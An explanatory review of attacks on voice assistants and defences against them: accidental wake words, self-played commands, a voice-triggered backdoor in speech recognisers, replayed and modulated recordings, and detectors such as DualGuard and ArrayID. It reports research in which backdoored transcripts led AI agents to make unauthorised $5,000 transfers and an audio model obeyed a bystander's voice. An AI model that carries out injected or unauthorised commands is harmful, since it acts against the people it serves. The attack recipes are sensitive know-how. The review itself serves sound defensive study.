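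Most manufacturers check the wake word again on their servers, which can run a larger model than the speaker can. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements* lists "Alex", "election" and "Alexis" among the words this second check is meant to reject. Schönherr and colleagues found that about half of the accidental triggers also passed the second check, although the proportion varied with the wake word. Microsoft's check let through only 8 of Cortana's 197 accidental triggers. When the server rejected a trigger, the Echo stopped listening within a second or two, but it had already uploaded a short piece of the household's conversation.

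Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix series to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the indicator lights and compared the footage with network traffic and, where possible, the companies' own logs. The highest rate they reported for a single device and series was 0.95 activations an hour, for an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Across all the series, the worst device in the American tests, a Cortana speaker, activated at 54 different moments, or about once every two and a half hours.

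The two studies found very different results for Apple's HomePod. It had the fewest triggers of the English-language smart speakers in Schönherr and colleagues' tests, but Dubois and colleagues counted 51 in less than half as many hours of audio. This may be partly because Schönherr and colleagues kept only triggers they could reproduce. Dubois and colleagues counted every activation they saw, and most recurred in less than a quarter of repeat tests. The choice of programmes may also matter, since Spanish dialogue in *Narcos* and mumbled or heavily accented speech in other series set off many activations.

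Both teams were mainly concerned with privacy. An accidental activation can unlock a door only if the words after the false wake word amount to a command for the lock. Dubois and colleagues found that typical activations lasted a few seconds and that one in ten on the HomePod lasted ten seconds or more. That would be long enough for "unlock the front door", but a television character would have to say it while the assistant was listening.

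The smart speakers in both studies are now old, and there is little public data on newer models. The most recent is in a Samsung paper, *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), which used 3,667 recorded interactions with a commercial assistant. Human reviewers had labelled 1,309 of them as unintentional. That share depends on how the researchers assembled the collection, so it is not an estimate of how often assistants wake by accident in homes.

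Saraswat and colleagues tried to catch false activations after the recogniser had produced a sensible transcript. They used a language model to assess each interaction's sound, wording and context, and to block it if the model's confidence that nobody had meant to call the assistant reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the model let through 75 per cent of the unintentional activations and wrongly blocked 11 per cent of the genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. They then added a memory of earlier mistakes, which the system infers from the user's reaction, since a user who says "stop" has probably been interrupted and one who repeats a request has probably been ignored. The memory cut the two error rates to 59 and 7 per cent.

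At a required confidence of 85 per cent, however, the memory raised the share of unintentional activations let through from 45 to 57 per cent, while cutting wrongly blocked requests from 21 to 7 per cent. Some of the interactions in this test had also supplied the patterns in the memory, which may make the results look better than they should. Door locks pose a further problem because the owner says "stop" only after the bolt has moved, and an absent owner does not react at all.

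### Wake words on television

In January 2017, a television news presenter reporting on a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa repeated the child's words on air, and Echo speakers in viewers' homes processed them as a command. Later that year, Burger King deliberately used the same effect in an advertisement that, as VentureBeat recalled, made smart speakers around the country look up the ingredients of a Whopper. The result was harmless, but it fits the definition of unauthorised triggering, and the intent makes it closer to an attack than the news broadcast, in which the presenter was careless at worst.

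Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints to stop some recordings from waking Alexa. A fingerprint is a compact description of how a recording changes over time, built from short, overlapping slices of sound that may start every hundredth of a second, according to Popular Science's *An 'acoustic fingerprint' should keep Alexa from waking*. When Amazon has an advertisement in advance, it fingerprints the whole recording and can store the fingerprint on Echo speakers. When a speaker detects "Alexa", it compares the surrounding sound with its stored fingerprints and does not respond if one matches.

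Schönherr and colleagues found that a first-generation Echo had room for only 50 fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, with about 40 new ones arriving each week. Amazon's servers check the sound against a larger collection. In its guide *Audio Fingerprinting*, Amazon asks advertisers to submit television advertisements at least 12 working days before broadcast. It also asks for distinctive sound, not silence, in the three seconds before and after the wake word, because the match is otherwise unreliable.

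Amazon gets no such notice of a live programme, so it relies on many speakers sending it the same sound at once. Its servers can recognise the coincidence, create a fingerprint on the spot and tell the speakers to ignore the request. According to Amazon's figure, reported by Fortune (2018), this stops 80 to 90 per cent of devices from responding. At that rate, if a programme woke a million speakers, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond. Popular Science's reporter tested the system some time after the original broadcast by playing a recording of the comedian Stephen Colbert telling Alexa to buy paper towels. The reporter's Echo Dot woke briefly and then switched off.

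Neither method helps with a recording that is new to Amazon and plays in only one house. If a burglar plays "Alexa, unlock the front door" outside the kitchen window, the servers have no stored fingerprint to match, and no other households are sending the same sound. Even a small change in wording or voice produces a new recording. According to Amazon Science's *Audio watermarking algorithm is first to solve "second-screen problem" in real time*, fingerprinting needs a separate entry for every instance of Alexa's name, so checking takes more work as the collection grows.

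The same article describes an alternative in which the producer adds a watermark, a faint, repeated noise pattern, to the soundtrack. A room distorts all the repetitions in much the same way, so the speaker can find the pattern by comparing the sound with itself. In Amazon's experiments, about two seconds of watermarked sound were enough for almost perfect detection at more than 20 feet. One detector can cover any number of programmes, but only if their producers add the watermark, which an attacker would not do.

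Amazon Science's *How Alexa Is Learning to Ignore TV, Radio, and Other Media Players* describes a system that learns the typical frequencies of sound from media players and locates the source by comparing when the sound reaches each of the Echo's microphones. Location helps because a television stays in one place, while people tend to move about. This can work on unknown programmes, but an owner may also sit still, and somebody can carry a phone that is playing a recording.

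### A speaker that obeys itself

According to the guide for advertisers, Amazon knows of no reliable way to stop an Echo from waking itself when it plays an advertisement that contains its wake word. Amazon advises advertisers to use a phrase such as "just ask" instead of the wake word.

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Echo correctly interpreted commands in audio files it was playing itself. An attacker who could get the Echo to play a chosen file therefore needed no loudspeaker near the house. The researchers used the attack to control household appliances, buy unwanted items, alter a linked calendar and eavesdrop on the user. By exploiting this and other flaws, they got the Echo to carry out commands correctly 99 per cent of the time. Exploiting one of the other flaws, which concerned the Echo's volume, doubled the rate at which it recognised its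 own commands, on average.

Esposito (2023), in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, divides such attacks into six phases, which he calls the VOCODES kill chain. A kill chain is a list of steps that an attacker has to complete, so a defender who blocks one of them can stop the attack. Five phases structure his account of the attack on the Echo:

- reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the device and its surroundings
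- audio weaponization, which means preparing the spoken commands
- initial foothold, which means getting the Echo to play them. Esposito did this through a radio station, a Bluetooth connection and audio inside a third-party Alexa app
- exploitation, in which the Echo hears its own output and carries out the command
- persistence, in which the attacker keeps control, for example by giving the user realistic answers to later requests

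For the house with the electronic lock, the attacker's ability to play audio through the speaker itself matters most. An internet radio station in another country could make the kitchen speaker say "unlock the front door", and the command would come from a device the household trusts. Like any plainly spoken command, it would work best when nobody was home to hear it. Schönherr and colleagues found that the older Echo scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1 and normally accepted scores above 0.57, but lowered the threshold to 0.43 while playing music. This presumably helped owners interrupt a song, but it may also have made the Echo easier to wake with its own output.

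Esposito reported three vulnerabilities to Amazon: the Echo's response to its own commands, the volume flaw, and a fault involving chains of pauses that helped an attacker keep control. He writes that Amazon acknowledged them and "(partially) fixed" them. Amazon's advice to advertisers is undated, so it doesn't show whether current speakers still respond to their own commands, but it suggests that the underlying problem is hard to remove.

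Esposito objects to rejecting all artificial speech because disabled people often use synthetic voices to operate their assistants, and existing defences would treat them as attackers. He proposes several levels of tolerance, including one at which the device discards commands from its own loudspeaker but accepts other synthetic speech. To implement this level, he trained a twin network, which processes two inputs with identical copies of one neural network and compares the results. He found that it outperformed the leading anomaly detection methods. It covers only the device's own loudspeaker, so stopping a phone that plays a recording next to the Echo would require a different defence.

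### Deciding whether speech is meant for the device

Wake words, fingerprints and self-recognition each deal with one source of unwanted commands. Device-directed speech detection is more general and tries to detect whether a person is talking to the assistant. It matters most when a device keeps listening for follow-up requests, because users don't say the wake word before them.

Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, cite research showing that people tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to devices than to each other. But a short phrase such as "turn that on" can sound the same whether the speaker is addressing the assistant or a partner, so a listener would have to know what came before to tell which was meant.

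Their system therefore uses several microphones to suppress sound from other directions, estimates from the sound alone whether the utterance is meant for the device, and then adjusts that estimate using the recent conversation. If its confidence is too low, it discards the audio. On 60 hours of English recordings with several speakers, 89 per cent of the utterances it passed on were meant for the device, and it passed on 83 per cent of all utterances meant for the device. With a camera, the figures rose to 97 and 93 per cent.

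Without the conversation history, a score that combines the two measures fell from 0.95 to 0.57 in the version with a camera. Kim and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous utterances, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use. They work for the company that developed the system, and they tested it on the company's own recordings. Private data is common in this field. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) also relies on in-house recordings, including 2,700 hours for training, and reports error rates separately for three ways of starting an assistant. Results like these are hard to compare between companies.

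Even a perfect detector of device-directed speech would not establish that a command is genuine. A recording of the owner telling the speaker to unlock the door has all the features of device-directed speech, since the owner was addressing the device. An actor who says "Alexa" on television may also speak exactly as people speak to assistants. If the system uses conversation history, it may be more likely to accept an intruder's command just after the owner has asked about the weather, because another request is then more likely. None of the tests described here used an attacker who was trying to sound like a user.

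### Whether audio models ignore bystanders

When an assistant is built on an audio-language model, the model may have to separate the user from other people in the room. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with SH-Bench, a benchmark in which a main speaker talks while a bystander says something unrelated and often private. Its test set has 200 clips, half recorded by pairs of volunteers and half mixed from recordings of meetings. Each clip comes with ten multiple-choice questions, five about each person, and every question includes "I don't know" as an option.

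Zhan and colleagues put the questions in two ways. In general mode, the model should answer everything. In selective mode, the instructions describe the main speaker and tell the model to ignore everyone else, so "I don't know" becomes the right answer to any question about the bystander. The overall score is the harmonic mean of four accuracies, one for each person in each mode:

*SE* = 4 / (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + 1/*a*₄)

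A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so a model cannot score well by refusing every question.

| Model | Main speaker, selective mode | Bystander, general mode | Bystander, selective mode | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 66% | 59% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 84% | 43% | 45% | 56% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 96% | 67% | 31% | 59% |
| Llama-Omni2 14B | 33% | 15% | 87% | 34% |
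| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 96% | 48% | 48% | 64% |
| The same Qwen model after extra training | 93% | 82% | 94% | 90% |

Llama-Omni2 protected the bystander best among the models without extra training, but mostly because it also refused questions about the main speaker. Kimi-Audio understood the bystander's speech about as well as Gemini did but was much worse at withholding it. Gemini's 59 per cent may overstate its protection of the bystander. It missed a third of the bystander questions even when it was supposed to answer them, so some of its "I don't know" answers may reflect a failure to understand the speech rather than a refusal to disclose it.

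The extra training used another 3,768 audio mixtures, with paired instructions to answer or to refuse. It nearly doubled the Qwen model's accuracy on bystander questions in selective mode and improved its understanding of bystanders in general mode. So a model can learn this skill, at least for recordings that resemble the training material. The commercial models tested are several generations old.

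SH-Bench measures whether a model reveals what a bystander said, not whether it obeys a bystander's command. A model could refuse to repeat a neighbour's "unlock the front door" and still call the tool that opens the lock. It could also repeat the words while the software around it blocks the action. Liu and colleagues' AudioAgentSecurity benchmark comes closer to measuring obedience, and Gemini 3 Pro followed the second voice in most of its trials. Wang and colleagues add that an assistant with long-term memory may store misattributed speech and act on it in a later conversation, which neither benchmark would detect.

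### When the owner's voice is the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London describe an attack in which the owner really is speaking to the device. They built a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. In most earlier audio backdoors the trigger was an added sound or an altered voice, so the attacker had to reach the victim's microphone. Here the trigger is one person's natural voice. When that person speaks, the model writes what the attacker chose, but it transcribes everyone else normally.

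The owner might ask for the weather, and the transcript might read "What's the weather? Unlock the front door." The request would pass speaker verification because the voice is the owner's, liveness detection because the speaker is a living person, and device-directed speech detection because the owner is addressing the device. Only the last of the four conditions for command authenticity fails, because the assistant acts on words the owner did not say.

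#### How the attacker trains the model

The attacker needs access to the model only during fine-tuning, when an already trained model is trained further, and takes no action afterwards. The attacker could be a malicious employee or a compromised supplier.

Although a recogniser evens out the differences between speakers, its internal representations keep traces of who is speaking. Krčo and colleagues first strengthened those traces. They trained the model on 251 speakers to transcribe speech and identify the speaker at once, by minimising

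*L* = *L*words + 0.3 *L*speaker

where each part measures one kind of error. In a second phase they trained it on the target's speech with false transcripts, together with other people's speech and correct transcripts. They used two minutes of real recordings of the target and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. Four or six minutes of real speech worked no better.

They tested the result on real recordings from other sessions. The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the false transcript was "I am hacked".

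| Model | Target's clips with the false transcript | Other people's clips with the false transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92% | 4% |
| Whisper-medium (OpenAI) | 90% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77% | 4% |

These are averages of three training runs. Whisper's results varied widely between runs so, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, a single attempt could fall far from the average. With four other actors as targets, Whisper's rate was only 50 to 68 per cent. The two Qwen models, which take sound directly into a language model, were less selective on another collection of ordinary speech than in the table. They produced the false transcript for 26 and 19 per cent of its clips, which would soon alert their users.

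#### From a false transcript to an action

Krčo and colleagues then trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to whatever Dench said, and it did so for 93 per cent of the clips. They passed samples of these transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 57, Claude Sonnet in 71 and Claude Opus in 82. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages suggests that the attack would work on roughly 45 to 77 per cent of the target's utterances. There was little to indicate an attack, because the transcript reached the agents as the user's own request.

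A subtler version added or removed a "not", so that "do not unlock the front door" could become an instruction to unlock it. It succeeded in 35 per cent of suitable clips and made the model noticeably worse at transcribing everyone else. Changing the meaning of whatever the target says is harder to learn than producing one fixed sentence, and without the first training phase the success rate fell to 13 per cent.

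#### What could stop it

If the assistant read the command back before acting, an owner who was listening would hear the added words. But the owner's answer would pass through the same compromised model, which might add the instruction again. Comparing the transcript with one from an independently trained recogniser looks more promising, although Krčo and colleagues did not test this and it would be harder to apply to a model that produces no transcript.

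Disguising the owner's voice before it reached the model greatly weakened the backdoor, but most of the backdoor's effect returned once the malicious training included disguised speech. Further fine-tuning on clean speech worked much better for Whisper, cutting the success rate to 2.3 per cent or less even without recordings of the target. On the smaller Qwen model, one of the clean datasets lowered the average success rate only from 46 to 32 per cent, so a company that adapts such a model for its own speakers could pass the backdoor on to its customers.

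## Replayed recordings and the test of live speech

A burglar outside the kitchen window might play a recording of the owner saying "unlock the front door". The voice and the words are right, but the command lacks freshness because the owner spoke it earlier. The recording may come from a phone call, an online video or a conversation on the doorstep.

Several other attacks also use the owner's voice, or something like it, but break different conditions for command authenticity.

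| Attack | What reaches the microphone | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of the owner giving the whole command | Spoken now |
| Relay | The owner's live voice, carried from elsewhere, for example over a phone call | Addressed to this device |
| Mimicry | A living person imitating the owner | Right speaker |
| Cloning | Computer-generated speech in the owner's voice | Right speaker |
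| Splicing | Words cut from several recordings and joined into a command the owner never gave | Spoken now, and words intact |

A sound wave contains no record of when the words were spoken, so liveness detectors test for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker. They are therefore useful against replayed, relayed, cloned and spliced speech, but not against a skilled impersonator speaking live.

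### Why a better voice match does not help

Speaker verification checks whether a voice matches the owner's, so a replayed recording of the owner can pass that check. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, measured the effect for a public contest in detecting fake speech. Their verification system's equal error rate was 6.48 per cent when it had to tell the right speakers from other people, but 45.44 per cent when it had to tell them from replays of their own voices, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

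A stricter threshold would reject the owner about as often as the replays, so it doesn't solve the problem. A more accurate model might accept even more replays, because engineers train these models to recognise a person despite a poor microphone, an echoing room or background noise, and these are the main ways a replay differs from live speech.

### What recording and playback add

Let *X*(*f*) be the strength of the owner's voice at frequency *f*. A live command reaches the assistant as

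live(*f*) = *X*(*f*) · *K*(*f*)

where *K* describes how the kitchen and the assistant's microphone strengthen or weaken each frequency. A replay goes through more stages:

replay(*f*) = *X*(*f*) · *A*(*f*) · *R*(*f*) · *H*(*f*) · *K*(*f*)

Here *A* is the effect of the room where the attacker made the recording, *R* is the effect of the recorder and *H* is the effect of the loudspeaker. The detector receives only the product and must determine whether it includes *A*, *R* and *H* without knowing *X* and often without knowing *K*. An echoing kitchen can change a live voice much as an echoing room changes a recording, so a detector trained in one house may fail in another.

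According to *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020), the loudspeaker leaves the clearest mark on a replayed recording. Loudspeakers of limited size reproduce low frequencies poorly, so a replay is weaker below about 500 hertz, where much of the power of a human voice lies. The casing also resonates, adding a faint sound between 20 and 60 hertz, which is too low for a person to produce.

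Wang and colleagues considered the recorder's effect negligible, but this may be true only of good recorders. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that smart glasses tend to distort recorded speech more than phones do. It also reports that two loudspeakers playing the same sentence weakened frequencies above 4 kilohertz in different ways, so no single pattern identifies a replay.

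Echo is another cue, because a command that an attacker records and replays in the same room picks up that room's echo twice. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) reports that detectors did better in rooms with more echo, although speaker verification did worse.

### The ASVspoof contests

Much of the research on replay detection has used recordings from the ASVspoof contest series. The 2017 contest dealt only with replay and attracted 49 entries, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). Its recordings were made with 15 playback devices and 16 recorders in varied surroundings. The replays in the final test came from devices absent from the training data, according to *Audio-replay attack detection countermeasures* (2017). *Voice Spoofing Detection Corpus for Single and Multi-order Audio Replays* (2019) later tested a baseline detector from this contest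 on a different collection and found that its performance depended on the surroundings and equipment used for its training recordings.

In 2019 the organisers simulated the rooms and devices by computer, which gave them plenty of data at little cost. They also held back a smaller set of real replays without telling the contestants.

| Detector | Equal error rate, simulated replays | Equal error rate, real replays |
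|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| Runner-up | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| A baseline supplied by the organisers | 11.04% | 12.73% |

The winning system was almost perfect on simulated replays but poor on real ones. The baseline, which had performed very poorly in the contest, did better on real replays than both the winner and the runner-up. The leading systems had apparently learned features of the simulation that real loudspeakers and rooms do not produce.

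The 2021 contest used real replays in nine rooms, but contestants still had to train their detectors on the simulated recordings from 2019. The best equal error rate was 24.25 per cent, and the best baseline's was 38.07 per cent. The organisers ranked the entries by a cost that also takes speaker verification into account:

cost = 0.1291 + 1.68 *P*reject + 0.8709 *P*accept

*P*reject is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects, and *P*accept is the share of replays that it accepts. A detector that accepted everything would score 1, and a perfect detector would score 0.1291 rather than 0 because speaker verification makes its own mistakes. The winner scored 0.6824, so it achieved only about 36 per cent of the reduction that a perfect detector would have.

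Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) analysed the same contest at greater length in *ASVspoof 2021*. They found that replays were harder to detect when the attacker had a better microphone or loudspeaker, or had recorded from closer to the person speaking. Cutting the silences out of the recordings also made the detectors notably worse. Replaying a sentence does not change the length of its pauses, so the detectors must have been using the sound within the pauses, such as background noise, which an attacker could easily remove.

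The contest's "genuine" speech consisted of studio recordings played through a high-quality loudspeaker, not people speaking in the room. The organisers made the replays by recording that sound and playing it again, so contestants had to distinguish speech played once from speech played twice. A real person might be easier to tell from a loudspeaker than one loudspeaker is from another, so the error rates may be too pessimistic for a home. But a detector that learned to accept a good loudspeaker as genuine would protect a front door poorly. Liu and colleagues list recording human talkers as future work.

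### Results in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues found few later studies that used the 2021 replay recordings. Some researchers still use the easier, simulated replays from 2019. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 5.09 per cent on them, but on the development set rather than the final test set. Given what happened to the 2019 winner, that figure is weak evidence of how well the system would perform in a real kitchen.

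Much of the newer work concerns attackers who play computer-generated speech through a loudspeaker, which can hide the traces that show the speech is generated. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) replayed generated speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Replay raised the equal error rate of the best of six detectors from 4.7 to 18.2 per cent.

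*EchoFake* (2025) contains both human and generated speech, each in original and replayed versions. It has 16 replay conditions for training and testing, and four more, with different equipment in a larger room, for the final test only. Using this dataset, He and colleagues trained a detector that separately judges whether a human or a computer produced the speech and whether a loudspeaker played it. For the second judgement, they combined a large pretrained network with an older set of spectral measurements known to work on replays.

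Their detector had an equal error rate of 3.05 per cent in the unseen conditions, compared with 11.86 per cent for the baseline published with the collection. Without the older measurements, the detector's rate would have been 8.11 per cent. Its 3.05 per cent is a large improvement on the 2021 contest, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

The detector was much weaker at identifying the type of sound. Its F1 score was 61 per cent for replayed human speech, the category that includes the burglar's recording of the owner. F1 combines the share of a category's sounds that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Some of these mistakes would not matter to a household, because a lock should stay shut whether the replayed voice is human or generated. The F1 score for live human speech was 94 per cent, so most of the confusion was probably between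 kinds of attack.

On Müller and colleagues' recordings, which the detector had not trained on, the F1 score for replayed human speech fell to 38 per cent. He and colleagues also built a Chinese collection of about 185,000 replayed generated sentences, using nine loudspeakers and ten recorders. Unfamiliar devices reduced detection more than an unfamiliar speech generator did. The detector recognised 97 per cent of the replays when only the generator was new to it, 83 per cent when only the devices were new and 74 per cent when both were. In both this collection and *EchoFake*, the loudspeakers were no more than half a metre from the microphone, whereas a smart speaker in a kitchen may have to classify a voice from across the room.

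### Correcting for the loudspeaker

If a detector relies on the way a loudspeaker changes the spectrum, an attacker can try to cancel the change in advance. Wang and colleagues call this a modulated replay attack. Their correction, *H*⁻¹, strengthens whatever the loudspeaker weakens, and the reverse:

*H*⁻¹(*f*) · *H*(*f*) = constant

Suppose the owner's voice has a strength of 8 at 200 hertz and 2 at 1,000 hertz, and the loudspeaker reproduces the lower tone at a quarter of its strength. A plain replay gives 2 and 2, which sounds thin. If the attacker first makes the lower tone four times as strong, the loudspeaker gives 8 and 2, the same balance as the live voice.

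They tested the attack with six playback devices, from an iPhone to a television, against eight published detection methods. The table gives the range over the six devices for four of those methods and for DualGuard, the defence they propose.

| What the detector measures | Plain replays detected | Modulated replays detected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shape of the spectrum | 90–96% | 2–8% |
| Spectrum with some timing information | 87–100% | 36–59% |
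| High frequencies | 90–94% | 12–39% |
| Very low frequencies | 97–99% | 5–8% |
| DualGuard | 89–91% | 98–100% |

The detection method based on very low frequencies was the best overall against plain replays but one of the worst against modulated ones. A high detection rate against attackers who do not know about a detector is therefore weak evidence that it will catch attackers who do.

DualGuard makes two checks, and a command has to pass both. The first looks for modulated replays. The correction in these replays restores the strength of each frequency but not its exact timing, and the mismatch leaves tiny ripples in the sound wave, known as ringing. Ringing increases the number of measurements that are higher or lower than all their close neighbours, so DualGuard counts them.

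The second check detects plain replays. It adds up the sound's power from the lowest frequency to the highest and averages the running totals. If four bands contain 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent of the power, the running totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.9. A replay with less low-frequency power, split 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent, gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.7. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 0.817 and treated anything lower as a replay.

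The DualGuard researchers also offer a mathematical proof that a modulated replay always leaves some ringing, but it does not guarantee that a household device can measure it. DualGuard was most accurate with a recorder that took 96,000 measurements a second. At 44,100, the lowest rate they tried, its accuracy fell to about 85 per cent, and many speech systems use only 16,000. They recorded in a quiet laboratory. Even in their noisiest test, the noise had one ten-thousandth of the power of the speech, far quieter than a kitchen with the extractor fan on. DualGuard was 87 per cent accurate on replays from the 2017 contest and 84 per cent accurate on those from 2019.

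### Using several microphones

Many smart speakers have a ring of microphones, which helps them pick out a voice in a noisy room and can also help detect replayed recordings. A mouth and a loudspeaker differ in shape and size and send sound out in different patterns, so small differences between the signals at each microphone may reveal which one produced the sound. An attacker can correct the spectrum at one microphone more easily than at six at once.

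Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, used this idea in a system called ArrayID. They presented it at a security conference in August 2022, although a copy posted online in 2025 can make it look newer. For each frequency, ArrayID measures how much the sound varies from one microphone to the next. In their simplified model, the sound at microphone *k*, at distance *d*ₖ from the source, is

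*y*ₖ = *C* e^(−*αd*ₖ) *s*

where *s* is the original sound, *C* a constant and *α* the rate at which air absorbs that frequency. Taking logarithms and then the standard deviation over all the microphones removes everything they have in common:

std(log *y*ₖ) = *α* · std(*d*ₖ)

When a person walks across the kitchen, every distance *d*ₖ changes, but the spread of these distances barely changes. In a simulation with six microphones on a ring with a 5-centimetre radius, the spread varied by less than a hundredth of a millimetre as the source moved between one and three metres away. With two microphones, it varied between 0 and 7 centimetres, depending on the direction of the source.

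Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID on 10,241 live commands from 20 people and 22,539 replays through 14 devices. They used development boards with six or eight microphones because users cannot get the raw sound from commercial speakers. ArrayID accepted 13 of the replays and rejected 40 of the live commands, an accuracy of 99.84 per cent.

Those results come from people and devices that also appeared in the training data. Other tests were harder:

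- In a different room, accuracy was 99.3 per cent.
- With people who had not enrolled, it was 93 per cent on average and 75 per cent for the worst case.
- With white noise at 65 decibels, about as loud as conversation, it fell to 86 per cent.
- Against modulated replays, it was 100, 97 and 93 per cent for three playback devices.

The problem with new users could be fixed by having each owner enrol with live speech, and the owner would not need to supply fake recordings. When Meng and colleagues trained ArrayID on a person's live speech and on replays of other people, it detected 99.68 per cent of the replays of that person. About 50 commands, or less than three minutes of speech, were enough for 99.14 per cent accuracy overall.

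The result against modulated replays does not follow from the model. The model treats a mouth and a loudspeaker as single points, so a replay whose spectrum matches live speech should also match its variation between microphones. Meng and colleagues explain the difference by saying that neither is really a point. That is plausible, but it means the support for ArrayID comes more from the experiments than from the derivation. Their modulated attack also corrected for only one microphone, and an attacker who knew about the ring of microphones might try to correct for more of them.

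#### Acoustic maps and unfamiliar rooms

Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, map how much sound arrives from each direction. For each of 3,731 directions, their method shifts the microphone signals in time so that sound from that direction lines up, adds them together and measures the power in several frequency bands. A neural network with only about 6,000 parameters then classifies the maps as live or replayed.

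Neri and Virtanen used ReMASC, which they describe as the only public collection of real replays recorded with several microphones at once. It contains 9,240 genuine and 45,472 replayed recordings from 55 speakers, made outdoors, in two enclosed spaces and in a moving vehicle. The equal error rates for the maps were 21.6 per cent on recordings from the device with two microphones, 19.9 per cent with four, 10.1 per cent with six and 19.7 per cent with seven. They conclude that more microphones help, but the device with seven did only about as well as the one with four. The seven-microphone device also recorded nothing above 8 kilohertz, so it may have missed some useful detail.

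The table shows how well the detector worked in a type of environment that was left out of its training data. M-ALRAD is a rival method with about 300,000 parameters that learns how to combine the microphone signals. TECC uses hand-designed spectral measurements.

| Surroundings | Maps, seen | Maps, unseen | M-ALRAD, seen | M-ALRAD, unseen | TECC, seen | TECC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
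| Outdoors | 14% | 27% | 8% | 14% | 13% | 27% |
| First enclosed space | 19% | 42% | 6% | 20% | 28% | 35% |
| Second enclosed space | 12% | 28% | 8% | 15% | 10% | 32% |
| Vehicle | 22% | 43% | 14% | 24% | 9% | 50% |

Every method had higher error rates in unfamiliar surroundings. TECC was the best of the three in a familiar vehicle but no better than chance in an unfamiliar one. M-ALRAD was the most robust, but its equal error rate was still 15 to 20 per cent in new indoor spaces. Since a manufacturer cannot record replays everywhere its customers will use a product, the "unseen" columns are the better guide to how the product will perform.

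ArrayID looks stronger on ReMASC, with 97.78 per cent accuracy on 12,023 of its recordings. But accuracy can be a misleading measure here, because a program that called every recording in the full collection a replay would be right 83 per cent of the time. Meng and colleagues also did not report ReMASC results with one type of environment held out. Their own test in a different room is encouraging, but it covered only one room and one playback device.

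### What false rejections cost

A household notices a detector mainly when it rejects genuine commands. If the owner gives 20 commands a day and the false rejection rate is 5 per cent, the detector rejects an average of one a day, and the chance of at least one rejection on a given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The next table applies the same calculation to the published results, using the equal error rate as the false rejection rate where a study gives no other figure.

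| Detector and test | False rejection rate | Genuine commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| ArrayID, enrolled users | 0.39% | One every 13 days |
| ReplayFactor, unseen conditions | 3.05% | About four a week |
| M-ALRAD, unseen surroundings | 14–24% | Three to five a day |
| Acoustic maps, unseen surroundings | 27–43% | Five to nine a day |

DualGuard's two checks had false alarm rates of up to 8 and 5 per cent, so together they could wrongly refuse as many as two or three commands a day.

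Nearly all of a replay detector's refusals would be mistakes, because replay attacks are rare. Suppose a burglar tries one replay in 500 days, during which the owner gives 10,000 commands. A detector with a 5 per cent false rejection rate would refuse about 500 of the owner's commands. Long before the attack, the owner will probably have learned to repeat refused commands or have switched the detector off. Repeating a command may not help, because whatever caused the first refusal, such as a fan or a cold, is still there. If the assistant allows many attempts, the burglar can also repeat the recording.

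A manufacturer can lower the false rejection rate by accepting more replays, or can check only commands where a mistake would be serious. If two of an owner's 20 daily commands concern the lock and the assistant checks only those, a 5 per cent false rejection rate means one refusal every ten days on average. The owner can still play music without a check.

### Asking for an unpredictable phrase

An assistant can test directly whether a command is being spoken live, instead of examining the sound for traces of a loudspeaker. In this method, called challenge and response, the assistant hears "unlock the front door", picks a random phrase, such as "purple window seven", and asks the owner to repeat it. It then checks that the words are right and that the voice is the owner's. Both checks have to use the same answer, because otherwise a burglar could pass the first by saying the phrase and the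 second by playing a recording of the owner.

A stored recording fails this test even when played through a perfect loudspeaker, because the owner did not know the phrase when the attacker made the recording. But anyone who records the owner saying a fixed spoken code can replay it.

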